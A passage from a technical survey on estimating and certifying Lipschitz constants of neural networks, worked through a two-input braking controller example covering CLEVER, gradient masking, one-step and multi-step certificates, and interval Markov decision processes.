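- There may be no stable shape at all. Weng and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm of g takes only finitely many values. As batches grow, their maxima all become equal to the largest of these values, which leaves no spread to fit. For the braking controller's z, every sample is exactly 4.
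- The batches may be too small. In the ten-input example above, batch maxima lie around 0.46, while the formula for the tail holds only near the corner, which almost no batch reaches. The fit must then extrapolate from points that carry little information about the endpoint.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a sample departs from a given distribution. For each network they studied, the test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution on at least 93 percent of images. This support is weaker than it seems because they fitted the distribution to the same maxima that they tested, which makes rejection less likely. A good fit to most of the maxima also does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the endpoint.

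Attacks offer a more direct check, because if an attack finds a change of size d that flips the label, a valid lower bound on the distance cannot exceed d. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the Euclidean CLEVER score exceeded the size of a successful attack for 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class. For two other large classifiers, this happened for at most 4 percent of images. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. The excess was larger on a small CIFAR-10 network when the target was the second most likely class, with an average score of 0.599 and an average attack size of 0.262.

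The experiments also included an estimator from 1996, which fits the same distribution to slopes between pairs of random points. It did much worse because random points in a high-dimensional ball are far apart, so the slope between them averages out the steep places.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round a network's input to one of 255 levels. This hardly changes the output, but it makes the gradient zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER would therefore estimate a constant of zero for a network that may be very sensitive. Hiding a network's sensitivity by making its gradients useless is called gradient masking.

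A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it falls outside CLEVER's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which makes the constant finite. If the ramps take up one ten-millionth of a single input's range, there is a 95 percent chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss them. On the ramps, the function is ten million times as steep as the original network. ReLUs can produce such ramps, and interval arithmetic would include their slopes in its bound.

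Goodfellow adds that masking can arise by accident, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates so far that its computed gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that its random points are likely to fall outside small regions with masked gradients. They intend it for designers who know how their network processes its input. If such a designer has added a staircase function, CLEVER can apply it in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

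They tested BPDA on a 121-layer image classifier with two transformations that mask gradients. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 after reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. Neither transformation inflated the scores, and all three averages were below the attack's average of 0.206.

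The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. The estimate is still not a bound, and BPDA can introduce error. Suppose h rounds an input x up to the next multiple of 0.25, and the margin is h(x) − 0.1. At x = 0.01 the margin is 0.15 and BPDA gives a slope of 1, so the score is 0.15. But moving x by 0.01, to 0, changes the margin to −0.1 and flips the decision.

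The same reply proposes a second-order score for smooth activations such as tanh. It uses the gradient at x0 and the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, in the ball. With a for this largest norm, b for the gradient norm at x0 and γ for the margin there, the score is

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, or R if that is smaller.

This distance is proven if the true value of a is used, but the method estimates a from samples with the same extreme value fit, so the objection still applies. On a seven-layer tanh network, the new score was slightly higher than the old one when the target was the second most likely class (0.026 against 0.024) and lower when the target was random (0.036 against 0.049).

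### Sampling compared with exact values

In their 2020 comparison, Jordan and Dimakis used exact constants from LipMIP to measure the errors of both sampling methods. The networks and boxes were the same as for the sound bounds:

| Method | Points sampled | Digits: error | Digits: time | Ten inputs: error | Ten inputs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000 | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |
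| CLEVER | 512,000 | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |

On the digit networks, which have 784 inputs, CLEVER used 512 times as many points and an extrapolation, yet reduced the shortfall by only five percentage points. If an estimate is 37 percent too low, a distance computed by dividing by it is 59 percent too long. On the networks with ten inputs, the extrapolation made CLEVER overestimate the constant. That error is on the safe side, but a user without the exact value could not have known whether the estimate would be too high or too low. These figures are also averages, so an average of +28 percent does not rule out underestimates on some networks.

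Jordan and Dimakis also tracked several estimators while a network was training and found that the estimators' absolute errors grew. An estimator that does well on an untrained network may therefore do worse on the trained controller.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

Random samples can still bound the gradient norm over most of the box. With 95 percent confidence, the gradient norm exceeds the largest value among 1,000 uniform samples on at most 0.3 percent of the box, regardless of the number of inputs. This is consistent with the ten-input example. The typical sample maximum there was 0.46, far below the constant of 0.786, but the gradient norm exceeds 0.46 on very little of the box.

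Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, define a similar property for pairs of inputs. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, and draw x and y independently from D. The network f is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant k if

Pr( ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ k‖x − y‖, given that ‖x − y‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The condition on r restricts the statement to pairs that are close together, and ε is the share of those pairs that may violate the bound. With ε = 0 and no limit on r, the statement becomes the ordinary Lipschitz condition on the inputs that D can produce.

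Their algorithm, PROLIP, proves part of such a statement without sampling any gradients. It represents D by a generative model, a second network that turns a vector of random numbers into a realistic input. PROLIP takes a box of these random vectors and uses interval arithmetic to find a box that contains every input the generator can make from them. It then uses interval gradients to bound the classifier's Lipschitz constant over that input box, much as Fast-Lip does. Finally, it calculates the probability that two random vectors both fall in the original box. With at least this probability, two inputs drawn from D satisfy the bound.

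A full proof would have to add up many boxes until they covered enough probability. Mangal and colleagues only sketch this search and leave open how to choose the boxes. Their experiments suggest the search would be very hard. The random vectors had 100 entries, and the largest boxes allowed each entry to vary by 0.1 either way. Even where the distribution is densest, the probability that a random vector falls in such a box is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The bounds were also loose. On a handwritten-digit classifier, they ranged from 11 to 18 when each entry could vary by 0.00001, but they were all 115 for variations of 0.001 and 0.1. At those two sizes, the input box covered the classifier's whole input range, so the bound was in effect global.

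The guarantee for a controller depends on whether D describes the states it will encounter. If D is uniform over the braking controller's box, a bound of 0.708 on how fast p(brake) changes fails for only about 0.8 percent of pairs of very close inputs. But these failures are all near the corner where the vehicle closes slowly on a distant obstacle. If every approach starts there, a violation occurs on every approach.

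The guarantee carries over to inputs from another distribution only if there is a limit on how much that distribution differs from D. If no close pair is more than ρ times as likely in operation as under D, at most a fraction ρε of the close pairs in operation violate the bound. A controller's inputs are especially likely to depart from D because its actions influence which states come next, so retraining the controller can change the distribution. The two inputs in the pairs that matter are also dependent, since they are either a true state and its faulty reading or two successive states.

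### Checking a sound bound and refuting a claim

The Lipschitz constant lies between any sampled gradient norm and any sound upper bound, so the ratio of the two limits how much the upper bound can overestimate it. For the braking controller, a sampled value of 0.715 means the interval bound of 1.25 is at most 75 percent too high. Gradient ascent raises the lower bound to 0.786, which reduces the maximum overestimate to 59 percent. Branch and bound gives an upper bound of 0.786 as well, so the constant is 0.786. A good lower bound also speeds up branch and bound, because the program can discard every case whose upper bound is below it.

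If the upper and lower bounds are far apart, their ratio does not show which one is far from the true value. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of heavily compressed language models, uses the largest sampled gradient as the lower bound and the product of the layers' constants as the upper bound. It describes the product as very loose and cautions that the sampled value reflects only the points in the sample.

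A single pair of inputs is enough to refute a claimed bound. If a specification requires p(brake) to change by at most 0.7 per unit of input, the points (0.5, −0.5) and (0.51, −0.49) violate it, because p(brake) changes by 0.779 per unit between them. Checking this requires two evaluations of the network and no derivatives. Gradient ascent is a good way to find such pairs, and the engineer can then retrain the controller to account for the steep region.

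Sampled gradients can also expose errors in verification software. If a correctly computed gradient norm exceeds a supposedly sound bound, the bound is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' rounding example, one gradient from a suitable part of the box, computed with enough digits, would have shown that the three programs' bound was too low.

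## Certifying a single control decision

A sound bound on the Lipschitz constant of an action's probability lets one evaluation of the network at a reference state x0 certify a single decision. This one-step certificate guarantees that the probability stays above a threshold for every input within distance r of x0 and inside the analysed box. Its implications for the vehicle's action depend on how the controller turns probabilities into actions. For one decision, bounds on the logits often give a stronger guarantee than the probability's Lipschitz constant, which is more useful for claims about all pairs of nearby states.

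### From a constant to a certificate

Let L be a sound bound on the constant of p over the box, and let x be any input in the box within r of x0. By the definition of the constant, |p(x) − p(x0)| ≤ Lr, so

p(x) ≥ p(x0) − Lr.

If the right-hand side is above a threshold θ, so is p(x), and this holds for every radius below (p(x0) − θ)/L. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general result that a function f with constant L that is positive at x0 stays positive at every point closer than f(x0)/L. Here f is p − θ. If the radius reaches beyond the box, the certificate covers only the inputs inside the box, because L bounds the slope of p only there.

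A certificate centred on a true state covers every sensor reading whose error is at most r. An engineer can instead centre it on a reading, so that it covers every true state that could have produced that reading.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this kind of property step-wise. It consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the network's output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, its sensor readings vary within known limits, and the score for "forward" must never be the highest. Checking this doesn't require a model of the robot's motion, so general-purpose network verifiers can do it.

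### Three rules for choosing an action

If the controller samples its action from p, a lower bound of 0.559 means that the vehicle brakes with a probability of at least 55.9 percent in every covered state. It may still coast with a probability of up to 44.1 percent, and only a lower bound of 1 would rule out coasting.

A controller can instead brake whenever p(brake) exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. Its action changes abruptly at the threshold, but p(brake) varies continuously, so a certificate with θ = 0.7 proves that the controller brakes at every covered input.

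Taking the most probable action also produces jumps where two actions tie. The chosen action therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the certificate must instead show that its probability stays above that of every other action within r of x0. With two actions, p(brake) only has to stay above 1/2. With more actions, staying above 1/2 is sufficient but not necessary, since an action with probability 0.4 is chosen over actions with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. If p_i and p_j have Lipschitz constants L_i and L_j, action i remains more probable than action j when p_i(x0) − p_j(x0) is greater than (L_i + L_j)r.

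*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026), a study of large populations of interacting agents, handles the same discontinuity in two ways. If one action is clearly ahead of the others near the point of interest, the policy's choice is constant there. Otherwise, softmax can replace picking the top action, which makes the policy Lipschitz but also random.

A certificate has to state how the deployed controller chooses its action, because the method may differ from the one used in training. According to *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers commonly train a softmax policy and then deploy it to take the most probable action. At the corner (0.5, −0.5), where p(brake) is 0.731, the braking controller coasts in 26.9 percent of decisions if it samples from its output probabilities, and never if it takes the most probable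 action.

### The braking controller from its centre

At the centre (1, 0), p(brake) is 0.953, and a radius of 0.5 covers the whole box. Interval arithmetic gave a constant of 1.25, so the certificate guarantees p(brake) ≥ 0.953 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.328. The constant of 0.940 from linear bounds raises this to 0.483, and the exact constant of 0.786 raises it to 0.559. Only the exact constant is small enough to prove that "brake" stays more probable than "coast", and its bound of 0.559 is still far below the true minimum of 0.731.

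The remaining gap comes from the curvature of p. The rate of change of p(brake) is 0.181 at the centre and reaches 0.786 only at the corner, but the certificate uses 0.786 for the whole distance. A smaller radius helps because it both shortens the distance and lowers the constant. Even with the exact constant for each radius, this argument proves the decision only up to a radius of about 0.54, although "brake" actually stays ahead up to 0.75.

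### Certifying through the logit margin

"Brake" is the more probable action exactly when the logit difference z is positive. If K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of z over a box of radius r around x0, "brake" remains more probable throughout the box as long as z(x0) − Kr is positive. Here z(x0) = 3 and r = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives K = 5, so z is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 throughout the box, which certifies the decision and gives p(brake) ≥ 0.622. With the exact constant, K = 4, z is at least 1 and p(brake) is at least 0.731, which is its true minimum over the box. Since 4 is also the global Lipschitz constant of z, the certified radius is 3/4 = 0.75, which is the exact distance from x0 to the nearest input where the two actions are equally probable.

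A logit certificate also works for a threshold on p. Braking when p(brake) exceeds 0.7 is the same as braking when z exceeds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Under this rule, K = 4 proves that the controller brakes throughout the box, but K = 5 and all three constants of p do not.

With more than two actions, each competing action j has its own margin z_i − z_j and its own constant K_ij. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) divides each margin by its constant and takes the smallest result as the certified radius. The action with the second-highest score does not always determine this radius. A margin of 2 with a constant of 4 is certified to a distance of 0.5, but a margin of 3 with a constant of 12 is certified only to 0.25. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also uses a separate constant for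 each pair of classes, computed from the Euclidean norms of the layers.

Using a single constant L for the whole logit vector is simpler but gives a smaller radius. For the maximum norm, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a certified radius of half the margin between the top two logits, divided by L. Brau and colleagues give an equivalent formula. The factor of one half is necessary if we know only L, because one logit may fall at the rate L while another rises at the same rate, as with the logits x and −x. In the braking controller, the "brake" logit has constant 4 and the "coast" logit has constant 2, so L is 4 and the certified radius is 3/8 = 0.375, half the true distance.

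A large logit margin does not guarantee a large certified radius, because scaling up every logit raises the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization* likewise warns that training for larger logit margins may not move inputs farther from the decision boundary.

The sensor error may differ from one input to another, so *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives each input its own maximum error. To bound a logit margin from below, one can multiply the bound on each gradient entry by the maximum error in that input, then subtract the sum of these products from the margin at the centre. If closing speed may be wrong by 0.1 and proximity by 0.3, the interval bounds of 2 and 3 on the two gradient entries give z ≥ 3 − 0.2 − 0.9 = 1.9 around the centre.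 The true minimum is 2.0. Using a radius of 0.3 for both inputs with K = 5 would give a lower bound of only 1.5.

*CROP* (2021) changes the controller to obtain a usable Lipschitz constant. It averages each action's estimated value over random changes to the state, which makes the averaged values Lipschitz, and computes a radius from the gap between the two highest averaged values. Larger random changes make the values smoother but also shrink the gap, so they don't necessarily increase the radius. The certificate applies to the averaged controller, not the original one.

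### Bounding the output range directly

To certify one decision over one box, we can also skip gradients and bound z itself. Earlier sections derived three lower bounds on z over the example box: 0 from intervals, 0.5 from linear bounds and 1 from evaluating the corners. Softmax turns each into a lower bound on p(brake):

| Method | Value used | Proved lower bound on p(brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of p, intervals | 1.25 | 0.328 |
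| Constant of p, linear bounds | 0.940 | 0.483 |
| Constant of p, exact | 0.786 | 0.559 |
| Constant of z, intervals | 5 | 0.622 |
| Constant of z, exact | 4 | 0.731 |
| Range of z, intervals | z ≥ 0 | 0.500 |
| Range of z, linear bounds | z ≥ 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Range of z, corner evaluation | z ≥ 1 | 0.731 |

The interval range of z, computed as a step toward the constant of 1.25, proves more than that constant does. The same holds for the linear bounds. With two actions, the better of the logit certificate and the range is never weaker than the certificate from the constant of p, if that constant is K times the largest p(1 − p) over the computed range of z. Within r of x0, z can fall by at most Kr and cannot go below the bottom of its range. For each unit that z falls, p falls by at most the softmax factor, so p falls by at most that factor times Kr, which is Lr.

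An exact constant of p can still give a stronger guarantee than the constant of z. In the earlier example, z rises with slope 1 until it reaches 10 and with slope 100 after that, so its constant is 100, while the constant of p is 0.25. If the input starts where z is 10 and moves a distance of 1, the constant of z guarantees only that z stays at or above −90, which is too low to certify the decision. The constant of p guarantees a probability of at least about 0.75.

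Bacci and Parker bound the range directly for policies that choose actions at random. For each action, they use mixed-integer programs to find the lowest and highest logit over a region, then derive bounds on the probabilities from these separate ranges. If any action's probability varies too much, they split the region and repeat. In the cruise-control problem, they allowed a variation of 0.33 or 0.5.

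To save time, Bacci and Parker first sample 1,000 states in a region and split the region immediately if the sampled probabilities vary too much. The guarantee still holds because they solve the exact programs before accepting any region.

A bound on the range of outputs shows that the property holds if every output in the range is safe, and that it fails if every output is unsafe. If the range contains both, the bound is inconclusive, and the program has to split the inputs or use a tighter method. Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as a range that is entirely unsafe, but by their earlier definition, a single unsafe output is enough.

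A controller must choose an action even when no certificate succeeds. Everett and colleagues compute a lower bound on each action's value (the future reward the network predicts for it) over all the states that the sensor error allows. They choose the action with the highest lower bound. If one action is worth between 2 and 10 and another between 4 and 5, neither is certain to be better, but this rule picks the second. The rule does not work directly on softmax logits, because adding the same number to every logit in a state changes their lower bounds without changing the policy.

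### Claims about every pair of nearby states

The range of p(brake) gives the same limit on the change between two inputs, however close they are. In the braking controller's box, p(brake) lies between 0.731 and 0.993, so the range alone allows a difference of up to 0.262. The Lipschitz constant of 0.786 guarantees that p(brake) differs by at most 0.00786 between inputs 0.01 apart, and the largest actual difference is 0.00779.

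Claims about every pair of inputs are harder to verify than claims about one reference state. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call them two-safety properties because they compare two runs of the network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) presents the first automated check of these properties to account for softmax confidence. It joins two copies of the network, approximates softmax with linear pieces, and handles only two to five outputs. The 2026 method instead tracks two inputs through the network together and bounds their difference at each layer. The 2026 paper puts the limit of earlier tools at 15 ReLU neurons, while its own tool handled networks with 500 ReLUs or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs.

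The earlier definition of confidence-based robustness requires that no small change can overturn a confident decision. Athavale and colleagues found this too strict for some networks that seemed secure. Their weaker version requires only that two nearby inputs never lead to different decisions that are both confident.

A Lipschitz constant can prove both versions with simple arithmetic. The braking controller's global constant is 1.0, so p(brake) changes by at most 0.1 between inputs 0.1 apart. A decision with confidence above 0.6 therefore cannot flip within that distance, as the strict definition requires. For the weaker definition, a confidence level of 0.55 is enough, because if one state had p(brake) above 0.55 and the other had p(coast) above 0.55, their values of p(brake) would differ by more than 0.1.

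The engineer also has to compute a constant only once. The controller can then certify its decision at each new reading with just a forward pass and a subtraction. Brau and colleagues consider exact verification too slow for this purpose. Linear output bounds are faster, and the method that Everett and colleagues build on takes less than 200 milliseconds for an image of a handwritten digit. The constant of z can be reused in the same way and usually gives a larger certified radius, so it is the better default for taking the most probable action.

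### Differences between action distributions

The Lipschitz constant of p also limits how much sensor errors can degrade the performance of a controller that chooses its actions at random. The total variation distance between two action distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. With two actions, this distance is the absolute change in p(brake). The lemma of Akbaş and colleagues implies that, with any number of actions, the distance grows at most a quarter as fast as the fastest-changing logit difference.

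Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, bound the loss of expected reward when the controller sees false readings. If D is the largest total variation distance that a permitted error can cause in any state, the loss is at most αD, with

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R.

Here R is the largest absolute reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If every reading is within 0.01 of the true state, and both the reading and the true state always stay in the braking controller's box, D is at most 0.00786. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, α is 182, so the loss is at most 1.43. This limit is useful because the total discounted reward can vary by as much as 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 156 out of a possible 200, which is of little use.

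*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) combines this theorem with a bound based on the product of layer norms. For softmax policies it uses a factor of 1/4, which is too small because the paper measures logit changes by Euclidean length. A logit change of length d can change the difference between two logits by up to √2 d, so the correct factor is √2/4, or about 0.354. The error does not affect the paper's experiments, which used policies with continuous actions.

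Pedley and colleagues prove that deleting weights from a network never raises their bound, and conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust. But pruning can raise the network's true sensitivity. For example, deleting one output weight from the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) raises its Lipschitz constant from 0 to 1.

### Covering a box with a grid

If one reference point is too far from parts of the box, we can divide the box into equal cells of width w and evaluate p at the centre of each. In the maximum norm, every point in a cell is within w/2 of its centre. If p is at least θ + Lw/2 at every centre, it is therefore at least θ throughout the box.

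To prove that p(brake) is at least 0.68 over the example box, we can allow a margin of 0.05, which requires p(brake) to be at least 0.73 at every sampled point. The box has width 1, so N cells per dimension are enough if L/(2N) is at most 0.05. That takes 8 cells per dimension (64 evaluations) with the exact constant of 0.786, and 13 (169 evaluations) with the interval bound of 1.25. In six dimensions, with the same constants and widths, the counts would be 262,144 and 4,826,809, so overestimating the constant by 59 percent would require about 18 times as many evaluations.

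These counts allow for sampled values as low as 0.73, but the cell centres lie away from the corner where p(brake) is lowest. Once we know the values at the centres, 2 cells per dimension are enough with the exact constant and 6 with the interval bound. If we then split only the cells that fail, halving each in both dimensions, the interval bound completes the proof with 19 cells instead of 36.

The method appears under many names. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses it to reduce the search for misclassified inputs to a finite grid, with one Lipschitz constant per class. Preciado (2026) uses it in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* to prove that nearby trajectories of a system converge. He multiplies each coordinate's own rate by the cell's half-width in that coordinate and adds the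 results, so the cells can be narrower in the more sensitive directions.

Preciado notes that a grid check is sound but not complete, since it can reject a true claim whose margin is too small. If the check uses the constant of p, the number of cells needed in the braking example grows without limit as the threshold approaches the true minimum of 0.731. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) also lists as drawbacks that the method assumes the worst possible change between grid points and that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

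Applying the grid to z instead of p reduces the number of cells again. To prove p(brake) ≥ 0.68, we must show that z is at least 0.754. One cell is enough with K = 4, and three per dimension with K = 5.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) reports a much larger gain from a similar change. It uses a function of the form exp(V) and subtracts the allowance for the distance between grid points from V instead of from exp(V). In an example with V = 5, subtracting from V and then taking the exponential gives 145.5, while subtracting from exp(V) gives −51.6. The change allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

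### Stable decisions can still be wrong

A one-step certificate proves that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. Swapping the labels of the braking controller's two outputs would leave all its constants unchanged. The certificate would then prove that the controller assigns a probability of at least 0.731 to coasting towards the obstacle everywhere in the box. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that are confidently wrong. Correctness can also be harder to define for a controller. Everett and colleagues note that an image has a true label, whereas an action must be judged by its effect on the system, and some wrong actions are much worse than others.

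The certificate also does not show that p is calibrated. If p were calibrated, braking would be right in 90 percent of the cases where p(brake) is 0.9. Changing the softmax temperature can raise or lower p(brake) without changing which action ranks first, so a high certified probability is not evidence that braking is right.

The controller may choose differently outside the box. At (2, −1.5), where the vehicle approaches a distant obstacle very fast, z is −0.5 and p(brake) is 0.378, so the controller chooses "coast". Software can check that each reading lies in the box, but if readings may be wrong by up to r, a reading within r of the edge can come from a state outside. The vehicle can also leave the box after a certified decision, so a guarantee over many steps needs a model of the vehicle's motion.

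## Certifying a controller over many steps

A one-step certificate covers a single decision, but that decision changes the state in which the controller makes the next one. As a simple model of the vehicle's motion, suppose braking lowers the closing speed x1 by 0.2 and coasting leaves it unchanged. The proximity x2 then rises by a tenth of the new closing speed.

Under this model, a controller can make the right decision at every step and still hit the obstacle. Suppose contact happens at x2 = 0.6 and the vehicle starts at (1.5, 0.3). Three braking steps take it through (1.3, 0.43) and (1.1, 0.54) to (0.9, 0.63). The sensors are exact and "brake" has a probability above 0.98 at each step, but the vehicle starts too fast and too close to avoid contact.

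A safe approach can also take the vehicle out of the region in which a constant holds. From the centre of the box, (1, 0), three braking steps lead to (0.4, 0.18). The closing speed of 0.4 is below the box's lower limit of 0.5, so a constant proved over the box does not apply to the fourth decision.

### How sensor errors add up

Suppose the controller samples its action from its output probabilities, and each input in every reading may be wrong by up to d. To see how much these errors can change a trajectory, compare two copies of the vehicle that start in the same state, one whose controller gets exact readings and one whose controller gets faulty ones.

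At each step, both controllers use the same random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each controller brakes if u is below its own p(brake), so each still brakes with the correct probability. While both vehicles are in the same state x, one controller evaluates p(brake) at x and the other at x′, which is within d of x. These two probabilities differ by at most Ld, where L is the Lipschitz constant of p(brake). The controllers choose different actions only if u falls between the two probabilities, which happens with probability at most Ld.

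Until the controllers first disagree, the vehicles stay in the same state. If the motion has random disturbances, both copies can share those too. The probability that the controllers disagree at least once in T steps is therefore at most the sum of the T separate probabilities:

total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions ≤ T L d.

The probability of any event, such as a collision, changes by at most this amount. With L = 0.786, d = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 0.39. If the vehicle collides in 1 percent of approaches with exact readings, it collides in at most 40 percent with faulty ones. From 128 steps on, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Multiplying the probabilities of agreement gives the slightly better bound 1 − (1 − Ld)^T, which is 0.33 for 50 steps.

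The true state and the reading must both stay in the region where L was proved. If a vehicle with exact readings would leave the region, or come within d of its edge, with probability q, the bound becomes TLd + q. In the motion model above, a vehicle that keeps braking leaves the box after three steps, so the 50-step figure applies only if something else keeps the vehicle in the box, such as following a car of varying speed. The global constant of 1.0 holds everywhere, including outside the box, and gives a bound of 0.5 for the same 50 steps.

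For a controller that chooses at random, TLd is often much too high. It adds up the largest possible shifts, although a shift of less than one percentage point per decision largely disappears among the controller's own random choices. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, takes this into account. It adds up over steps, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence. With two actions, the divergence in one step is at most F(Kd)²/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference z and F is the largest p(1 − p) in the box. Together these facts give

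total variation distance ≤ (Kd/2) √(TF).

For the braking controller, K is 4 and F is 0.197, so the bound for 50 steps is 0.063 instead of 0.39. The collision rate of 1 percent could therefore rise to at most 7.3 percent. TLd is the smaller bound only when T is below 1/(4F), which here means a single step. If the controller always gives one action a probability near 1, F is small and TLd remains the smaller bound for more steps.

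With more than two actions, the same argument works if we replace Ld with the largest total variation distance between the two action distributions at one step.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, prove a version for discounted rewards, which extends the earlier result of Zhang, Chen and colleagues on false readings. If every reward lies between 0 and R and γ is the discount factor, faulty readings lower the expected total by at most

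R L d/(1 − γ)².

This bound follows from comparing the two copies of the vehicle. The controllers first disagree at step t with probability at most Ld, and the discounted rewards from then on total at most γ^t R/(1 − γ). Summing the product of these two limits over all t gives the bound. Like the earlier result, it is of little use when γ is close to 1.

### Grouping states into an interval Markov decision process

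TLd limits how far sensor errors can change the probability of failure, but not how high that probability was to begin with. Bacci and Parker bound the failure probability itself for a controller with exact readings and a known motion model. Their method follows groups of states instead of single states:

1. Enclose the possible start states in polyhedra, which can be as simple as boxes.
2. Bound the probability of each action over each group, and split the group if a range is too wide.
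3. For each action, compute a new group that contains every state the action can lead to.
4. Repeat from the new groups until the chosen number of steps is reached.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite network of groups of states in which each transition has a range of probabilities. A program then works backwards from the last step to compute each group's worst-case probability of failure. A group that contains any failure state gets the value 1, and every other group gets 0 if no steps remain. With steps remaining, a group's value is the highest average of its successors' values that the probability ranges allow. To find it, the program gives each successor its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the successors with the highest values first, up to each one's maximum. If the program has split a group, it keeps the highest value among the parts.

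The value of a starting group is an upper bound on the failure probability from every state in it, because the controller's true probabilities always lie within the ranges. The published proof instead assigns every transition its upper limit. These limits can add up to more than 1, but the theorem does not depend on that step.

Two steps of the braking controller are enough to see the effect of the ranges. Suppose failure means coasting at both of two decisions, and the state stays in the box for both. If the probability of coasting is at most c anywhere in the box, the probability of failure is at most c²:

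| How p(brake) was bounded over the box | Highest p(coast) allowed | Bound on coasting twice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| Linear bounds on z | 0.378 | 0.143 |
| Exact constant of p, 0.786 | 0.441 | 0.194 |
| Interval range of z | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Interval constant of p, 1.25 | 0.672 | 0.452 |

The interval constant overestimates the probability of coasting by a factor of 2.5 at each step. The factor is 6.25 after two steps and grows with every further step.

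Even the bound of 0.072 is far too high for a vehicle that starts at the centre, because it assumes both decisions happen at the worst corner. Under the motion model, the first decision happens at (1, 0), where p(coast) is 0.047, and coasting leads to (1, 0.1), where p(coast) is 0.039. The true probability of coasting twice is 0.0019, about a thirty-ninth of the bound. Smaller groups close this gap but need more computation.

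Bacci and Parker tested the method on three problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car must not run into the car in front. In the third, a controller with three actions must keep an inverted pendulum where it can still recover its balance. Some runs saved time by merging, which reuses an earlier group's result for any new group that lies inside it.

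| Problem | Decisions | Groups | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | rectangles, merged | 0 | 1 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | rectangles, merged | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | octagons, merged | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, merged | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, not merged | 0.031 | 152 min |
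| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles, merged | 0.057 | 71 min |

The bounds of 0.63 and 0 for the ball are for the same controller and the same starting states, so a high bound may come entirely from coarse groups and is no evidence of danger. The horizons are short because the number of groups grows with every step. Most of the horizons shown were the longest the researchers could check in three hours.

For these results, Bacci and Parker derive the probability ranges from bounds on the logits, not from a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant could also supply the ranges, but the table for the braking controller suggests that this usually reduces accuracy. To allow for sensor errors of up to d, one can compute each range over the group enlarged by d on every side.

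### Certificates with no time limit

A supermartingale certificate avoids following the vehicle step by step. It is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state and tends to fall as the system runs. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, which the section on single decisions introduced for its grid check, uses such functions to prove that a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. V has to meet three conditions:

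- V is at most 1 at every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed ε > 0. This condition applies only where V is below 1/(1 − ρ).

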